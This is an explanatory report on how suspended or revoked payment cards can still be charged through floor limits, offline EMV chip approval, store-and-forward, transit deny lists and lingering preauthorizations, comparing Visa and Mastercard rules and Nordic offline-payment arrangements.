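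Visa has been withdrawing the system in stages. Its 2024 rules required merchants to check the bulletin for purchases below the floor limit only through 12 April 2024. The bulletin and condition 11.1 continued after that date, and Visa's guidance still advises merchants to check the bulletin.

Visa is due to retire the rest on 23 October 2026, according to Marqeta's summary, though as of 7 October 2026 it could still postpone the date. Marqeta lists the retirement as mandatory and worldwide, and as requiring no development work by Marqeta.

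Marqeta doesn't give a reason or name a replacement. Zero floor limits have probably made the bulletin redundant, with online authorization replacing it. When every purchase needs authorization, a merchant that requests it gets an answer from the issuer's current record, and skipping it breaks the rules whether or not the card is on a list.

Marqeta doesn't mention the United States' separate National Card Recovery File, which merchants and banks may use only as the bulletin service's user guide specifies. The file will probably end with the service. Marqeta also doesn't explain what happens to purchases made just before the deadline. An issuer would ordinarily have until 3 January 2027 to dispute a purchase processed on 20 October, but the ground for the dispute would disappear three days after processing.

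### A card suspended an hour earlier

Suppose a cardholder suspends her card at noon on Monday. At 13:00 a thief uses it to buy a $30 umbrella in a shop with an old magnetic-stripe terminal and a $50 floor limit. The shop doesn't request authorization.

The issuer's record has been correct for an hour, but nobody checks it. The network's exception file doesn't help either, even if the issuer updated it at 12:01, because the network checks that file when an authorization request arrives and the shop hasn't sent one. This is worse than an outage at the issuer, when a prompt update to the file could have stopped the purchase.

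The remaining check is the shop's list, which could show the suspension only if an edition that included it arrived between noon and 13:00. If the shop receives one edition a week, at a time unrelated to the suspension, the chance that it arrives in that hour is 1 in 168, or about 0.6%. With a daily edition, the chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. Both figures assume that the issuer can add a card to the list instantly and that it lists temporary suspensions. The second assumption seems unlikely to hold for a card that the owner may only have mislaid.

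The issuer will probably pay for the umbrella. The shop was entitled to accept the card without requesting authorization, and condition 11.1 doesn't apply because the card wasn't in that day's bulletin. The issuer may still be able to dispute the charge as fraud.

If the owner had reported the card stolen a month earlier and the issuer had listed it, the shop could have found it in the bulletin. The shop would then bear the loss under condition 11.1 if the issuer disputed the charge on time and before the condition was retired. Once the condition is retired, the issuer can no longer use it to dispute the charge, and a shop that still has a floor limit also loses the bulletin. Some transit operators keep their own deny lists, but an ordinary shop may have nothing to check, so a card cancelled a month ago would be as hard to catch as one suspended an hour ago.

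If the shop's floor limit is zero, it has to request authorization for the umbrella, and the issuer declines. If the shop skips the request, it breaks Visa's rule, so the merchant's side should bear the loss.

The $50 limit also doesn't cap a thief's total spending. Ten $30 purchases at ten such shops come to $300, and each is below the limit. Unlike a chip, a magnetic stripe can't count the purchases.

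## Offline approval by the card's chip and the shop's terminal

The chip in a payment card can count purchases and hold a spending limit, so an issuer can let it approve small purchases without a connection. *Offline payments*, a guide from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains what happens when a shop loses its connection. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN. If the card has an offline function, the chip approves the purchase up to a certain amount, and the terminal stores the payment. Once the connection returns, the shop sends its stored payments to the acquirer, which pays the shop, and the issuer takes the money from the customer's account.

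The issuer learns of the purchase only at that last stage, perhaps a week or more later. The chip and the terminal run more checks than a shop does when it accepts a magnetic stripe below its floor limit, but these checks don't normally show whether the issuer has suspended the card.

### How the chip and the terminal decide

Chip cards and terminals follow a common standard called EMV. An offline purchase goes roughly like this:

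1. The terminal checks that the card is genuine, using its stored public key.
2. The customer enters the PIN, and the chip compares it with the PIN in its own memory.
3. The terminal checks the expiry date and compares the amount with the floor limit. It also reads two counters from the chip to work out how many purchases the card has made since it was last online.
4. The terminal records the results as flags and compares them with the acquirer's and the issuer's lists of reasons to decline or go online, which are called action codes.
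5. The terminal asks the chip to approve the purchase, go online or decline.
6. The chip checks its own running totals and answers with a cryptogram for one of those three outcomes.

The chip can be stricter than the terminal but never more lenient, so it can choose among all three answers (approve offline, go online to the issuer, or decline) only when the terminal requests offline approval.

When the chip accepts a request to go online but the terminal can't connect, the terminal does a second check using the list for lost connections. If no flag matches, the terminal can request approval from the chip, which this time can only approve or decline the purchase.

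The minimum terminal settings that Visa published for the United States show how the two rounds differ. Those terminals have a zero floor limit and so never approve anything offline, but terminals elsewhere use the same kinds of flags. Decoded with the EMV standard, the settings include these:

| Flag | With a connection | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|
| The card failed an authenticity check | Go online | Decline |
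| The card is on the terminal's list of cancelled cards | Go online | Decline |
| The card has expired | Go online | Decline |
| The amount has reached the floor limit | Go online | Decline |
| The card has passed its lower limit for offline purchases in a row | Go online | No effect |
| The card has passed its upper limit for offline purchases in a row | Go online | Decline |
| The terminal picked this purchase for a random check | Go online | No effect |

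Once the card reaches its lower limit, it requests online approval if a connection is readily available. If it stays offline long enough to reach the upper limit, it stops approving payments offline.

Only the second row concerns revocation. EMV terminals can therefore refuse a revoked card offline, but only if someone supplies them with a list of revoked cards. Visa is about to retire its list, the Card Recovery Bulletin.

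### Why a suspension doesn't reach the chip

This time, the cardholder from the earlier examples lives in Sweden. She suspends her plastic card at noon on Monday, and at 12:05 a supermarket loses its connection. At 12:10 someone who has her card and knows her PIN tries to buy groceries there for SEK 600.

The terminal tries to go online and fails. The card is genuine and hasn't expired, and the PIN is correct. The purchase is SEK 600, below the supermarket's floor limit of SEK 2,000. The cardholder used the card online on Sunday, so its offline counters are at zero. The terminal finds no reason to decline, and the amount is within the chip's limit, so the chip approves the purchase.

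The chip and the terminal used correct information, but all of it was either older than the suspension or came from inside the shop. The issuer signed the card's certificate when it produced the card, and the counters date from Sunday. The suspension is recorded in the issuer's database, and perhaps in the network's exception file, but the supermarket can't reach either.

The PIN protects against most thieves. Someone who finds the card can't get past step 2, and the chip stops accepting PINs after a few wrong guesses. The people who can use a revoked card offline are mainly thieves who have seen the owner enter the PIN, relatives who know it, and former customers whose accounts the bank has closed. Former customers may be the most awkward group for a bank, because they had the PIN and may still have the card.

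The expiry date is one control that works offline. Until that date, a revoked card can stay usable in offline shops unless its limit runs out or the issuer manages to change the chip.

### Blocking a card by script

Issuers change a chip by sending scripts in the reply to an online authorization request. A script can block the card or lower its offline limit.

When the issuer declines a purchase, its reply can include a script that blocks the card's chip. If the person with the suspended card had tried another shop whose terminal was online at 12:02, the issuer would have declined the purchase and could have blocked the chip. If it had, the offline attempt at 12:10 would have failed too. When the first attempt after the suspension is offline, the issuer can't send the script in time to stop it.

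Script delivery can fail because of the terminal, the card's status or a communication problem, according to *Mastering Offline Card Updates* by Cryptomathic, which sells software for sending scripts. The card, the terminal and the route between terminal and issuer must all support scripts. A contactless payment usually can't deliver one, because the customer takes the card away before the issuer's reply comes back. Cryptomathic's software keeps an undelivered script for the next suitable online purchase, and if several are waiting, it sends the one with the highest priority first. The issuer learns whether a script worked from data that comes back with a transaction.

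Scripts are therefore much better at raising the limits of good customers than at lowering those of revoked cards. In Iceland, for example, cards issued before 1 July 2026 will not work offline until the holder makes one purchase with the card inserted and the PIN entered, which updates the chip, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026). Most people will eventually do this in their normal shopping, but a person with a revoked card has no reason to put it in a connected terminal, where the issuer would decline it.

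An issuer can reduce the problem by starting every card with a low offline limit and raising it by script once the customer has a good record. This limits offline spending on new accounts that turn out to be fraudulent, but it doesn't help when a long-standing customer's card is stolen, because that card already has the higher limit.

From 2027, Mastercard recommends that issuers be able to change offline spending limits by script, according to Cryptomathic, which sells script software. This doesn't seem to be a requirement, since Cryptomathic would have every reason to mention one, but Mastercard's own text doesn't appear to be public.

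### Who pays for an offline approval

Mastercard requires issuers to accept offline-approved purchases at clearing, with no exception for cards they had already suspended. In the example, the issuer has to accept the grocery charge even though it can see that the suspension came before the purchase.

The issuer might still try to dispute the purchase as fraud, but that would probably be difficult because a genuine chip approved it after someone entered the correct PIN.

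Issuers can choose not to take the risk of offline approval, unlike that of stand-in processing. Mastercard's rule on offline purchases applies to an issuer that "elects" to process them. If a card doesn't offer an offline function, its chip must send the purchase online or decline it. Similarly, if for any reason the merchant's terminal can't process a purchase offline, it must try online, and decline the purchase if that fails too.

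Denmark's rules are broadly similar. According to Kjemtrup's analysis for the Danish central bank, *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure* (2023), the issuer typically bears all or part of the loss if the shop followed the card network's rules. If the shop broke them, for example by accepting a card without the chip's approval, the loss typically moves to the acquirer, which will often pass it on to the shop. A shop that follows the rules therefore has little financial reason to worry about revoked cards, while the issuer has a good reason to keep offline limits low.

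### The largest possible loss

Two limits restrict what someone can spend offline with a revoked card. Each purchase must stay within the floor limit, so a given number of purchases can't cost more than that number times the floor limit. The chip also keeps a running total, and all the purchases together can't exceed what remains of its offline limit. Both conditions must hold, so:

largest loss = the smaller of (remaining offline limit) and (number of purchases × floor limit)

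A card's remaining offline limit is its full limit minus any offline spending since its last online authorization. Most cards go online every few days, so the full limit is usually available at the start of an outage.

Here are the results for a floor limit of SEK 2,000:

| Remaining offline limit | One purchase | Two purchases | Three purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEK 1,000 | SEK 1,000 | SEK 1,000 | SEK 1,000 |
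| SEK 2,000 | SEK 2,000 | SEK 2,000 | SEK 2,000 |
| SEK 3,800 | SEK 2,000 | SEK 3,800 | SEK 3,800 |
| SEK 5,000 | SEK 2,000 | SEK 4,000 | SEK 5,000 |

The offline limits of Swedish cards aren't public, so these four figures are assumptions. The first is the SEK 1,000 in cash per adult that the Riksbank recommends households keep for a week of essential purchases. The second applies the same recommendation to two adults. The fourth is a guess at what a more generous bank might allow, and the third is what remains of that limit after the cardholder has spent SEK 1,200 offline.

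The floor limit makes no difference in the first two rows, because one purchase can use up everything the chip allows. It matters only when the offline limit is higher than the floor limit, and even then it only slows the spending. In the last row, for example, someone needs three purchases to spend SEK 5,000.

Some issuers also limit the number of offline purchases. If the card in the last row allowed only two, the largest loss would be SEK 4,000.

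The formula assumes that the chip adds the new purchase to its total before comparing the total with the limit. If a chip compared them first, the last purchase could take the total over the limit by as much as one floor limit.

Losses on a card with SEK 5,000 left under its offline limit can't exceed that amount, however long the outage lasts. The limit should also cover all later outages together, because the chip resets its total only after an online authorization, which the issuer won't approve for a revoked card. This might not hold if the owner lifts the suspension, or if the network approves a purchase in stand-in processing and so resets the chip's total.

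The calculation is for one card. If a thief steals a wallet with three cards and knows all the PINs, the total limit is the sum of the three cards' limits.

### The Swedish agreement

Sweden has made offline approval available on a large scale. Until then, the trend had been towards zero floor limits. In the autumn of 2024 the Riksbank began working with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers to keep card payments working during an outage. They agreed on a plan in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026.

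According to the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), the aim is for people to be able to buy food, medicine and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days. Each party agreed to strive for its share of the work:

- **Card networks** would set a floor limit of at least SEK 2,000 per purchase for shops selling essentials, at the issuer's risk when data connections fail. The Riksbank equates this with a standard of €200 in several other countries.
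- **Issuers** would give new cards an offline limit at least equal to what a household spends on essentials in a week. They would update older cards by script or replace them.
- **Acquirers** would put the new settings into shops' terminals.
- **Retailers** would set terminals to try every purchase online first, guard against abuse, and make sure the terminals can store a week's payments.

The plan works only with a physical card and a PIN. It doesn't cover contactless payments or cards that need the bank's online approval for every payment. Banks give these cards to customers, mostly under 18, who aren't allowed to overdraw their accounts.

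The requirement to try online first does the most to limit the use of revoked cards. Under an older floor limit, a shop could skip authorization for a small purchase even when its connection was working. In Sweden, the issuer can decline a suspended card whenever the shop has a working connection, so a thief can exploit the floor limit only while the connection is down. If only the issuer's system is down, the request can still go to stand-in processing, where the network can check its exception file.

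A terminal can't detect whether it lost its connection because of a nationwide cyberattack or a broken router in the back office. Unless something else restricts its use, offline approval can therefore also start during small local failures, which are presumably far more common than national ones.

The restriction to essentials may also deter some thieves. Groceries are harder to resell than headphones, although fuel and some medicines are easier. The restriction applies to the type of shop rather than the items bought, because card networks classify merchants and don't see what each customer buys. A supermarket would presumably qualify even if it also sold headphones.

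The plan started on schedule. The Riksbank's 1 July announcement, *Offline card payments* (2026), says the function covers the "vast majority" of Visa and Mastercard cards that participating banks have issued to adults. Ica Banken has joined the original six card issuers, and another pharmacy chain, Apoteket Hjärtat, has also joined the plan. The plan covers only staffed petrol stations. Other banks' cards may also work offline to a limited extent.

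Each bank agrees privately with the Riksbank on its offline limit and its timetable for updating older cards. The announcement doesn't say how many older cards the banks have updated, so how much someone could now spend with a typical revoked card is unclear. Some older cards probably still have the lower limits they had before the agreement, which reduce what their owners can spend in an outage and what a thief can spend.

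In its *Payments Report 2026*, the Riksbank also gives priority to an offline version of Swish, a Swedish mobile payment service, and it is studying the idea with Swish and the banks that own it. Swish payments don't use a card's chip, so an offline version would need its own way to limit what a suspended user can spend.

### Denmark, Norway and Iceland

Danish cards have worked offline since 1983, when banks launched Dankort, the domestic debit card, as an alternative to cheques and allowed payments without a balance check. Kjemtrup found that by 2023 banks typically set the offline limits of Visa and Mastercard cards at a few thousand kroner, and that Dankort's limits were a fair bit higher. A limit can be a total amount, a number of payments or both.

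Kjemtrup puts spending on food, medicine and fuel at about DKK 100 a day for an average person and DKK 250 for a family of four. A limit of DKK 3,000 would last the family 12 days and the single person 30. The bank could lose up to DKK 3,000 on a revoked card in either case, so a limit that suits a family exposes the bank to a larger loss than necessary when the customer is single. Banks set different limits for different groups of customers, according to their risk.

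Visa cards were the main gap in Denmark's arrangements for card payments during an outage. The Danish Payments Council, which the central bank chairs, reported in *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark* (2024) that at least 82% of adult cardholders had a card suitable for a week-long outage. The suitable cards were Dankort cards and most Mastercard cards. Visa's rules generally set the offline approval limit at zero, with exceptions such as unstaffed bridge tolls. Visa has since relaxed these rules and now allows offline approval in certain situations in sectors such as supermarkets, pharmacies and petrol stations, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Payment recommendations for merchants in physical commerce*.

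After an outage one Saturday evening, apparently in July 2025, Nets found that many Danish shops knew too little about their terminals' offline function. Some terminals switch to offline mode automatically, but staff have to switch others manually.

Denmark has since added a second method for supermarkets and pharmacies, deferred authorization, in which the shop accepts the purchase and asks the issuer for approval later. By spring 2026, according to the latest edition of the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*, all adults with a Danish Dankort, Mastercard or Visa card could pay offline for at least a week in most national supermarket chains. They can also use Apple Pay and Google Pay, which the Swedish plan doesn't cover. Other Danish shops still usually use approval by the chip for offline payments.

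In Norway, the domestic debit card system BankAxept has a *Backup solution* that lets customers pay with a PIN, or with a signature and an identity check. The issuing bank has to approve purchases over NOK 2,500 manually, so it can refuse a suspended card if the shop can reach it. BankAxept's description doesn't state a limit on the total of several smaller purchases, so the formula above can't give a maximum loss for Norway.

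| Country and method | What the customer needs | Limit per purchase | Total offline limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, agreement of 2025 | Physical card and PIN | At least SEK 2,000 | At least a week of a household's essentials |
| Denmark, approval by the chip | Physical card and PIN | Varies | Typically a few thousand kroner, more for Dankort |
| Norway, BankAxept backup | PIN, or signature and ID | NOK 2,500 without the bank's approval | Not stated |
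| Iceland, from July 2026 | Physical card and PIN | Not stated | ISK 50,000 per card, or more if the issuer allows it |

Iceland is the only one of the four with a published standard limit on a card's total offline spending. An Icelandic issuer that keeps to this limit can lose at most ISK 50,000 on a revoked card.

The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* says Sweden's neighbours Estonia and Latvia were using laws to establish offline payments, while Denmark relied on a voluntary agreement. Sweden also chose an agreement, which is probably quicker to reach than a law but leaves out any bank that doesn't sign.

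### Keeping payments going and keeping revoked cards out

When a payment system can't check a card's status, it can either fail open and approve the purchase or fail closed and decline it. Issuers would generally prefer offline purchases to fail closed, because they bear most of the losses. The Nordic central banks want purchases of essentials to fail open, up to a limit.

Their main reason is that people have few other ways to pay. In 2023, half of Danes carried less than DKK 100 in cash, according to Kjemtrup, and cash machines may not work during an outage. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) reports that 41% of Danes keep more than DKK 1,000 in cash at home, up from 33% in 2023, but most still keep less.

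The central banks also think a long outage has become more likely. Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) cites threat assessments that Norway faces its most serious security situation since the Second World War. Denmark already needed its backup when technical failures at Nets disrupted payments in July 2025 and May 2026, and its central bank says many grocery customers didn't notice the second disruption.

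However, Kjemtrup acknowledges that during such an outage banks and card companies can't refuse a payment or block a card, even if they know of fraud. He also notes that they usually keep their offline limits secret, partly to discourage misuse. This secrecy makes it harder for honest customers to plan for an outage. He still recommends easing the limits if necessary, so that people can keep buying essentials.

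A rough calculation supports him for long outages. If a million adults each need SEK 1,000 of essentials in a week, the total is SEK 1 billion. Suppose, as a guess, that for every 1,000 adults, one revoked card is held by someone who knows the PIN and spends the full SEK 5,000. Spending on those 1,000 cards would come to SEK 5 million, or 0.5% of the value of the essentials.

 

Honest customers who overspend probably cost more than revoked cards, because the chip can't check the balance either. The Riksbank raised both problems in 2025, asking how to curb abuse and who should bear the credit risk. The agreement put the risk on issuers and capped it with the floor limit and the chip's offline limit.

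The case for approving payments offline is weaker when only one shop loses its connection for ten minutes. As Kjemtrup points out, customers can often wait or go to another shop nearby, so declining their cards does little harm. But the loss on a revoked card can be as large as in a national outage, because someone can spend the chip's whole offline limit in a few minutes.

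## Purchases accepted first and authorized later

When a shop has lost its connection and the card's chip won't approve a purchase offline, the shop can still hand over the goods, store the payment details and ask the issuer for approval when the connection returns. This is called deferred authorization or store-and-forward. Unlike with offline chip approval, neither the chip nor the issuer has approved the purchase when the customer leaves.

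Revocation still works when a purchase is authorized later, because the issuer eventually checks its own current record. By then the buyer has the goods, and the merchant normally bears the loss.

### From the sale to the issuer's answer

EMV Connection's *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions* (2016), guidance from a U.S. industry forum on the move to chip cards, describes a sequence roughly like this:

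1. The chip produces a cryptogram for an online request, but the terminal gets no reply.
2. The terminal and the chip end the attempt as an offline decline.
3. The shop accepts the sale anyway and stores the card details, the amount and the cryptogram.
4. The customer leaves with the goods.
5. When the connection returns, the shop sends the stored request to the issuer.
6. The issuer approves or declines. If it approves, the shop submits the charge for clearing as usual.

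The shop's screen can therefore show a payment as accepted just after the chip has declined it. Corebaseit's developer explainer *Offline EMV vs Store-and-Forward* describes the payment software as fabricating this result.

Suppose a cardholder suspends her card at noon, and a shop loses its connection at 12:05. At 12:10, the shop sells $60 headphones to someone using her card. When the connection returns at 15:00, the shop sends the authorization request. The issuer correctly declines it because the card is suspended, but the buyer left nearly three hours earlier.

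The delay can also cause an honest purchase to be declined. Suppose the cardholder bought the headphones herself at 11:50, from a shop that was already offline, then mislaid her card and suspended it at noon. When the request arrives at 15:00, the issuer will probably decline it, although the card was still active at the time of the sale. She presumably still owes the shop $60, but the shop may not know who she is.

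Deferred requests also make the chip's transaction counter less useful for detecting copied cards. If a card is used at an offline shop and then at a connected one, the issuer receives the request for the second purchase first. According to EMV Connection, the networks cautioned issuers about declining purchases because the counter was out of sequence.

### What the merchant can lose

Merchants that use the payment processor Adyen are "fully liable" for failed charges, chargebacks and disputes on payments they process offline, according to Adyen's *Offline payments*. Under store-and-forward, the terminal approves the sale without any verification. If the merchant has also enabled offline approval by the chip, the terminal tries that first.

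The merchant limits the amount of each stored purchase and the number of purchases each terminal can store. It can also exclude some card types or refuse contactless payments while offline. On a phone or tablet used as a terminal, Adyen allows store-and-forward for 24 consecutive hours. A merchant that deletes the payment app before reconnecting loses its stored purchases and can't ask the issuers to pay for them. Store-and-forward also doesn't help when Adyen's own platform is down.

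Vori, which supplies checkout systems to shops, publishes its standard settings:

- at most 100 stored transactions
- at most $500 for each one
- at most 48 hours of storage

A full queue of 100 purchases at $500 each totals $50,000. Adyen reports that issuers approve at least 95% of store-and-forward payments. If they declined 5% of the $50,000, the shop would be short $2,500, though most of those declines would probably have nothing to do with revocation. None of Vori's three limits applies to an individual card. A chip's offline limit applies to the card across shops, but under store-and-forward each shop sees only its own sales.

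Whether a shop should accept these sales depends on its margin:

expected gain = chance of approval × price − cost of the goods

If a shop sells $100 of groceries that cost it $70, a 95% chance of approval gives an expected gain of $25. The same chance gives an expected loss of $2 on a $100 gift card that cost the shop $97. EMV Connection therefore advised merchants to consider the contents of the basket as well as the amount. The 95% figure comes from ordinary trading, and the share of bad cards could rise if people learned that a shop was accepting cards without checking them.

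Adyen offers to retry eligible declined payments automatically for a calendar month, except those flagged as fraud. This mainly helps when a customer was short of money. On a suspended card, a retry should succeed only if the owner lifts the suspension. Under the stricter 2016 guidance, merchants shouldn't resubmit a deferred request after the issuer had declined it.

### Charges that no issuer approves

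A merchant can also submit a charge for clearing without asking for authorization. EMV Connection calls this a force post, and in 2016 it advised issuers to try to process these charges unless the account was delinquent, or had been closed or suspended because of fraud. A cardholder who had only frozen a misplaced card might therefore still have had to pay. If the issuer sent the charge back, the merchant could bear the loss.

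Mastercard has a similar arrangement for planes, trains and ships whose terminals never have a connection. Airlines, caterers and some other merchants can complete a sale even though the card's chip has declined it. The cardholder must have passed a PIN check or verified themselves on their phone, and the sale must pass the terminal's risk checks. The acquirer submits the charge together with the chip's refusal, and accepts that the issuer may return it for lack of authorization. The arrangement doesn't cover duty-free purchases.

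| Method | Who approves before the goods leave | When the issuer can refuse | Who normally bears the loss on a revoked card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline chip approval | The chip | After clearing, if it has grounds for a dispute | Issuer |
| Deferred authorization | Only the merchant | When the stored request arrives | Merchant |
| Force post | Only the merchant | After the charge arrives for clearing | Merchant |

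Store-and-forward seems to conflict with Mastercard's 2025 rule that a merchant must decline a purchase it cannot process offline or online. But Mastercard helped review the 2016 guidance, and Adyen says the major card networks support the method. The rule may therefore describe how the terminal must end the attempt, leaving the merchant free to hand over the goods at its own risk.

### Why metro gates open before the issuer answers

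A shop defers authorization when it has lost its connection, but metro and bus operators do it routinely because their gates have to open quickly. American Express (2026) gives the requirement as 500 milliseconds or less. *ODA is a good thing and not only for transit operators* (2016), by the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion, reported that the card and reader typically took 300 to 400 milliseconds to exchange data and the issuer took another 500 to 2,000 to answer, for a typical total of at least 800 milliseconds.

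According to Visa's *Card Present Connect*, a guide for transit operators that use Visa's payment gateway, the gate checks that a tapped card is genuine, unexpired and not on the operator's deny list. The gate opens, and the operator then asks the issuer about the account, usually with a request for zero or a nominal amount. If the issuer declines, the operator adds the card to the deny list. Otherwise, the operator adds up the rider's fares, typically over 24 hours, and submits them as one charge.

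The deny list contains cards that have already failed on that operator's system. It isn't a copy of the issuer's record or the network's exception file, so a newly suspended card won't appear on it until someone taps the card and the issuer declines it. The first ride after a suspension therefore nearly always succeeds.

According to Visa's guide, the deny list updates every 20 minutes for American Express, Discover and Mastercard cards. For Visa cards, the operator distributes the list itself, and the guide gives no interval. Suppose someone taps a suspended card at 12:10, the issuer declines the payment at 12:11, and the next update reaches the gates at 12:20. The card would still open a second gate at 12:15 but not at 12:25. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, reports in *Open-Loop Systems Help Modernize Transit Payments* that operators can stop misuse after the first denial. They can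 do this only once the new list reaches the gates.

The gap can be longer if the card was still valid at the first tap. For Discover cards in the United States, the operator requests authorization for $1, and once the issuer approves, later taps need no authorization until the fares reach $15 or 14 days have passed. Mastercard's general rule, which some regions modify, also protects the operator from chargebacks for up to 14 days after the first tap if the issuer approved the request and the fares stay within a set limit. If a cardholder takes the metro on Monday morning and suspends her card at noon, the card could still open gates that evening under the earlier approval. It would probably fail on Tuesday if the operator totals fares daily and sends a new request for the next day's travel.

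### Who pays for the first ride

Shift4's *Transit Transaction Processing* (2024), an acquirer's technical guide, defines first ride risk as the risk an operator takes by letting a cardholder in before the issuer answers. Mastercard moves much of this risk to the issuer in countries that have adopted its First Ride Risk framework. The framework normally covers only cards issued in the operator's own country, and each country has a maximum amount. What the operator can collect depends on why the issuer declined:

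| Reason for the decline | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| Lost, stolen or restricted card | Charge the issuer immediately |
| Insufficient funds, or a general refusal | Retry at least nine times over 45 days, then charge the issuer |
| Expired card, or one that doesn't support deferred authorization | Bear the loss |

The issuer can therefore have to pay for a ride taken with a card it had already suspended, even though it declined the request. Mastercard's developer page *First Ride Risk* confirms that the issuer is liable for this charge. The card stays on the deny list until a new authorization request shows that the account is in good standing.

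If the account behind a token on a phone has been cancelled, Mastercard's clearing system may reject a fare charge because it can't match the token to an account. The acquirer can then collect the fare with a separate fee message.

It is less clear who bears the loss on Visa cards. Under Visa's guide, operators can charge for some declined first rides, including those on lost and stolen cards, but the merchant or acquirer assumes the risk. The Paypers' *Open loop payments in mass transit* reports that the limit protecting operators is available only in some regions. Elsewhere, the operator presumably bears the loss unless it can recover the fare from the rider.

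The fares charged to revoked cards are small compared with the delay that waiting for the issuer to approve each ride would cause. PaymentsJournal reports that 2 million riders a day tap to pay in New York. If one in 10,000 used a revoked card for a $3 ride, those fares would total $600 a day. Making every rider wait one more second for the issuer would add about 556 hours of delay a day.

### Online sellers that deliver before authorization

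An online shop can take an order while its payment processor is down, hold the parcel in the warehouse and request authorization later. If the card has been suspended, the issuer can then decline the payment while the shop still has the goods.

Mastercard's rules let merchants deliver before requesting authorization for some purchases that include e-commerce payments. At a self-service fuel pump, the merchant may request authorization after the driver has filled the tank, "at the risk of a possible decline or partial approval". The same is allowed after an electric vehicle has finished charging. In both cases the driver could use a card suspended an hour earlier and leave with the fuel or electricity, and the merchant would have to try to recover the money.

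Evidence that sellers of digital goods accept purchases before getting authorization is harder to find. Even under Visa's rule on combining very small online purchases, a U.S. seller needs an approval at the start of each session.

Some digital sellers could deliver before the issuer responds and lose very little if it declines. A streaming service, for example, can let a new customer start watching and cut off access if a decline arrives a few minutes later. A seller of gift card codes, however, may be unable to recover their value once the buyer has spent them, so it has good reason to wait the second or two that an issuer usually takes to answer.

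## Charges that arrive after the credential is revoked

The issuer normally pays a charge that it approved before the card was suspended, because the shop relied on that approval when it sent the goods. If suspending a card also cancelled earlier approvals, a customer could order something, wait for it to ship and then freeze her card to avoid paying.

Under Mastercard's rules for Maestro, its older debit brand, an issuer must accept the charge that follows a preauthorization if it is no larger than the approved amount. The rule has no exception for cards suspended between the approval and the charge. A Maestro approval generally lapses if the charge doesn't arrive within 20 minutes, though the rules differ in some regions. Approvals on Mastercard's main cards last much longer.

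### How long an approval lasts

The merchant's side, with guidance from Mastercard, chooses between a final authorization, which lasts seven days, and a preauthorization, which lasts thirty. This choice affects how long after a suspension a charge can still arrive. A preauthorization suits hotels and car rental firms, as well as an online shop that may find an item is out of stock or a phone company that may find that the number a customer wants to top up doesn't exist. Until September 2025, Mastercard also let merchants in parts of the Americas leave the type undefined, which gave them seven days.

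Visa used to set separate limits on how long an approval stayed valid and how long the merchant had to clear the charge. Visa announced in *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated to Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* that it would combine them into a single limit from 13 April 2024 and change its dispute rules to match. According to the bank TD's notice to its merchants, *Changes to Visa Rules on Maximum Allowed Time Frames for Authorization*, the limit runs from the first authorization and covers in-store purchases, remote purchases and charges that merchants start themselves.

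Neither notice is a good source for the number of days. *Visa Authorization Rules*, a page from the dispute-services company Chargebacks911, describes an extended authorization service for merchants that need more than ten days, which implies that ten days is the usual limit.

| Type of approval | Time to present the charge |
|---|---|
| Mastercard, final authorization | 7 days |
| Mastercard, preauthorization | 30 days |
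| Maestro, preauthorization | 20 minutes, with exceptions |
| Visa, usual limit | Apparently 10 days |
| Visa, purchases within India | 4 days |
| Visa, fuel pumps within Malaysia | 2 days |

Chargebacks911 also gives a limit of two days for all Visa purchases between European countries. That seems too short for an online shop that has to pack and ship an order, so a European merchant should check the figure with its acquirer.

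### An order that arrives in three parts

A single approval can cover several charges. Suppose a cardholder orders a lamp for $80, a chair for $160 and a shelf for $60 at 11:50 on Monday, 2 November 2026. The shop isn't sure everything is in stock, so it requests a Mastercard preauthorization for the full $300, and the issuer approves. The cardholder suspends the card at noon.

| Date | What happens | Amount that can still clear |
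|---|---|---|
| 2 November, 11:50 | The issuer approves $300 | $300 |
| 2 November, 12:00 | The cardholder suspends the card | $300 |
| 5 November | The shop ships the lamp and presents $80 | $220 |
| 20 November | The shop ships the chair and presents $160 | $60 |
| 2 December | Last day to present the shelf | $60 |
| 3 December | The approval has expired | $0 |

The last column follows from a simple sum, which holds until the approval expires:

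amount that can still clear = approved − already presented − reversed

The shop presents the charge for the chair 18 days after the suspension, and the issuer has to pay it. Charges totaling $240 arrive after the suspension without anyone making a new decision about the card.

Under Mastercard's rules, each partial charge carries a code showing whether more will follow. The issuer should reduce its hold on the account by the amount of each partial charge. When a charge arrives with the code for the last one, the issuer should release the rest of the hold, and the shop can't present anything more under that approval. A final authorization can also cover several charges, but the shop must then present them all by 9 November.

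The issuer has to match each charge to the right approval. Since October 2025, Mastercard has required acquirers to include a transaction link identifier, a reference number that the network assigns to the original purchase. According to SoFi Tech Solutions, this identifier can connect all of a transaction's messages, from the first request onwards. From 23 October 2026, issuers in the United States and Canada must be able to receive further matching data with each charge, according to Marqeta.

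This exposure is easier to measure than the offline spending that a chip can approve. At noon the issuer can add up the open approvals on the account to find the most that merchants can still collect under them. It could also show the customer these approvals in its app when she suspends the card, so that the charge for the chair doesn't surprise her.

The suspension can prevent the shop from extending the approval. If the shelf is still delayed on 30 November, the shop can send another preauthorization request for the same order. Mastercard treats a request for a zero amount as an extension of the shop's protection, and a request for a larger amount as both an extension and an increase. Either request goes to the issuer, which can decline it because the card is suspended. The original approval would still last until 2 December. From 3 December, the shop would have to request approval for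 the full price of the shelf, which the issuer could also decline.

### Cancelling an approval before the charge arrives

If the cardholder no longer wants the chair, she has to cancel the order with the shop before it ships. Suspending the card doesn't notify the shop, which may not find out until it next requests an authorization.

A reversal can cancel the whole approval or reduce it. Suppose the shop learns on 10 November that the manufacturer has stopped making the shelf. The shop sends a partial reversal that lowers the total from $300 to $240, and the issuer can release $60. The shop has 24 hours to do this, but Mastercard doesn't require the reversal if the shop presents the final, lower charge within that time. The general requirement also doesn't apply to fuel pumps or to the combined fares that transit operators charge. Once the approval has expired, the merchant shouldn't send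 a reversal, because the issuer is required to have released the hold by then.

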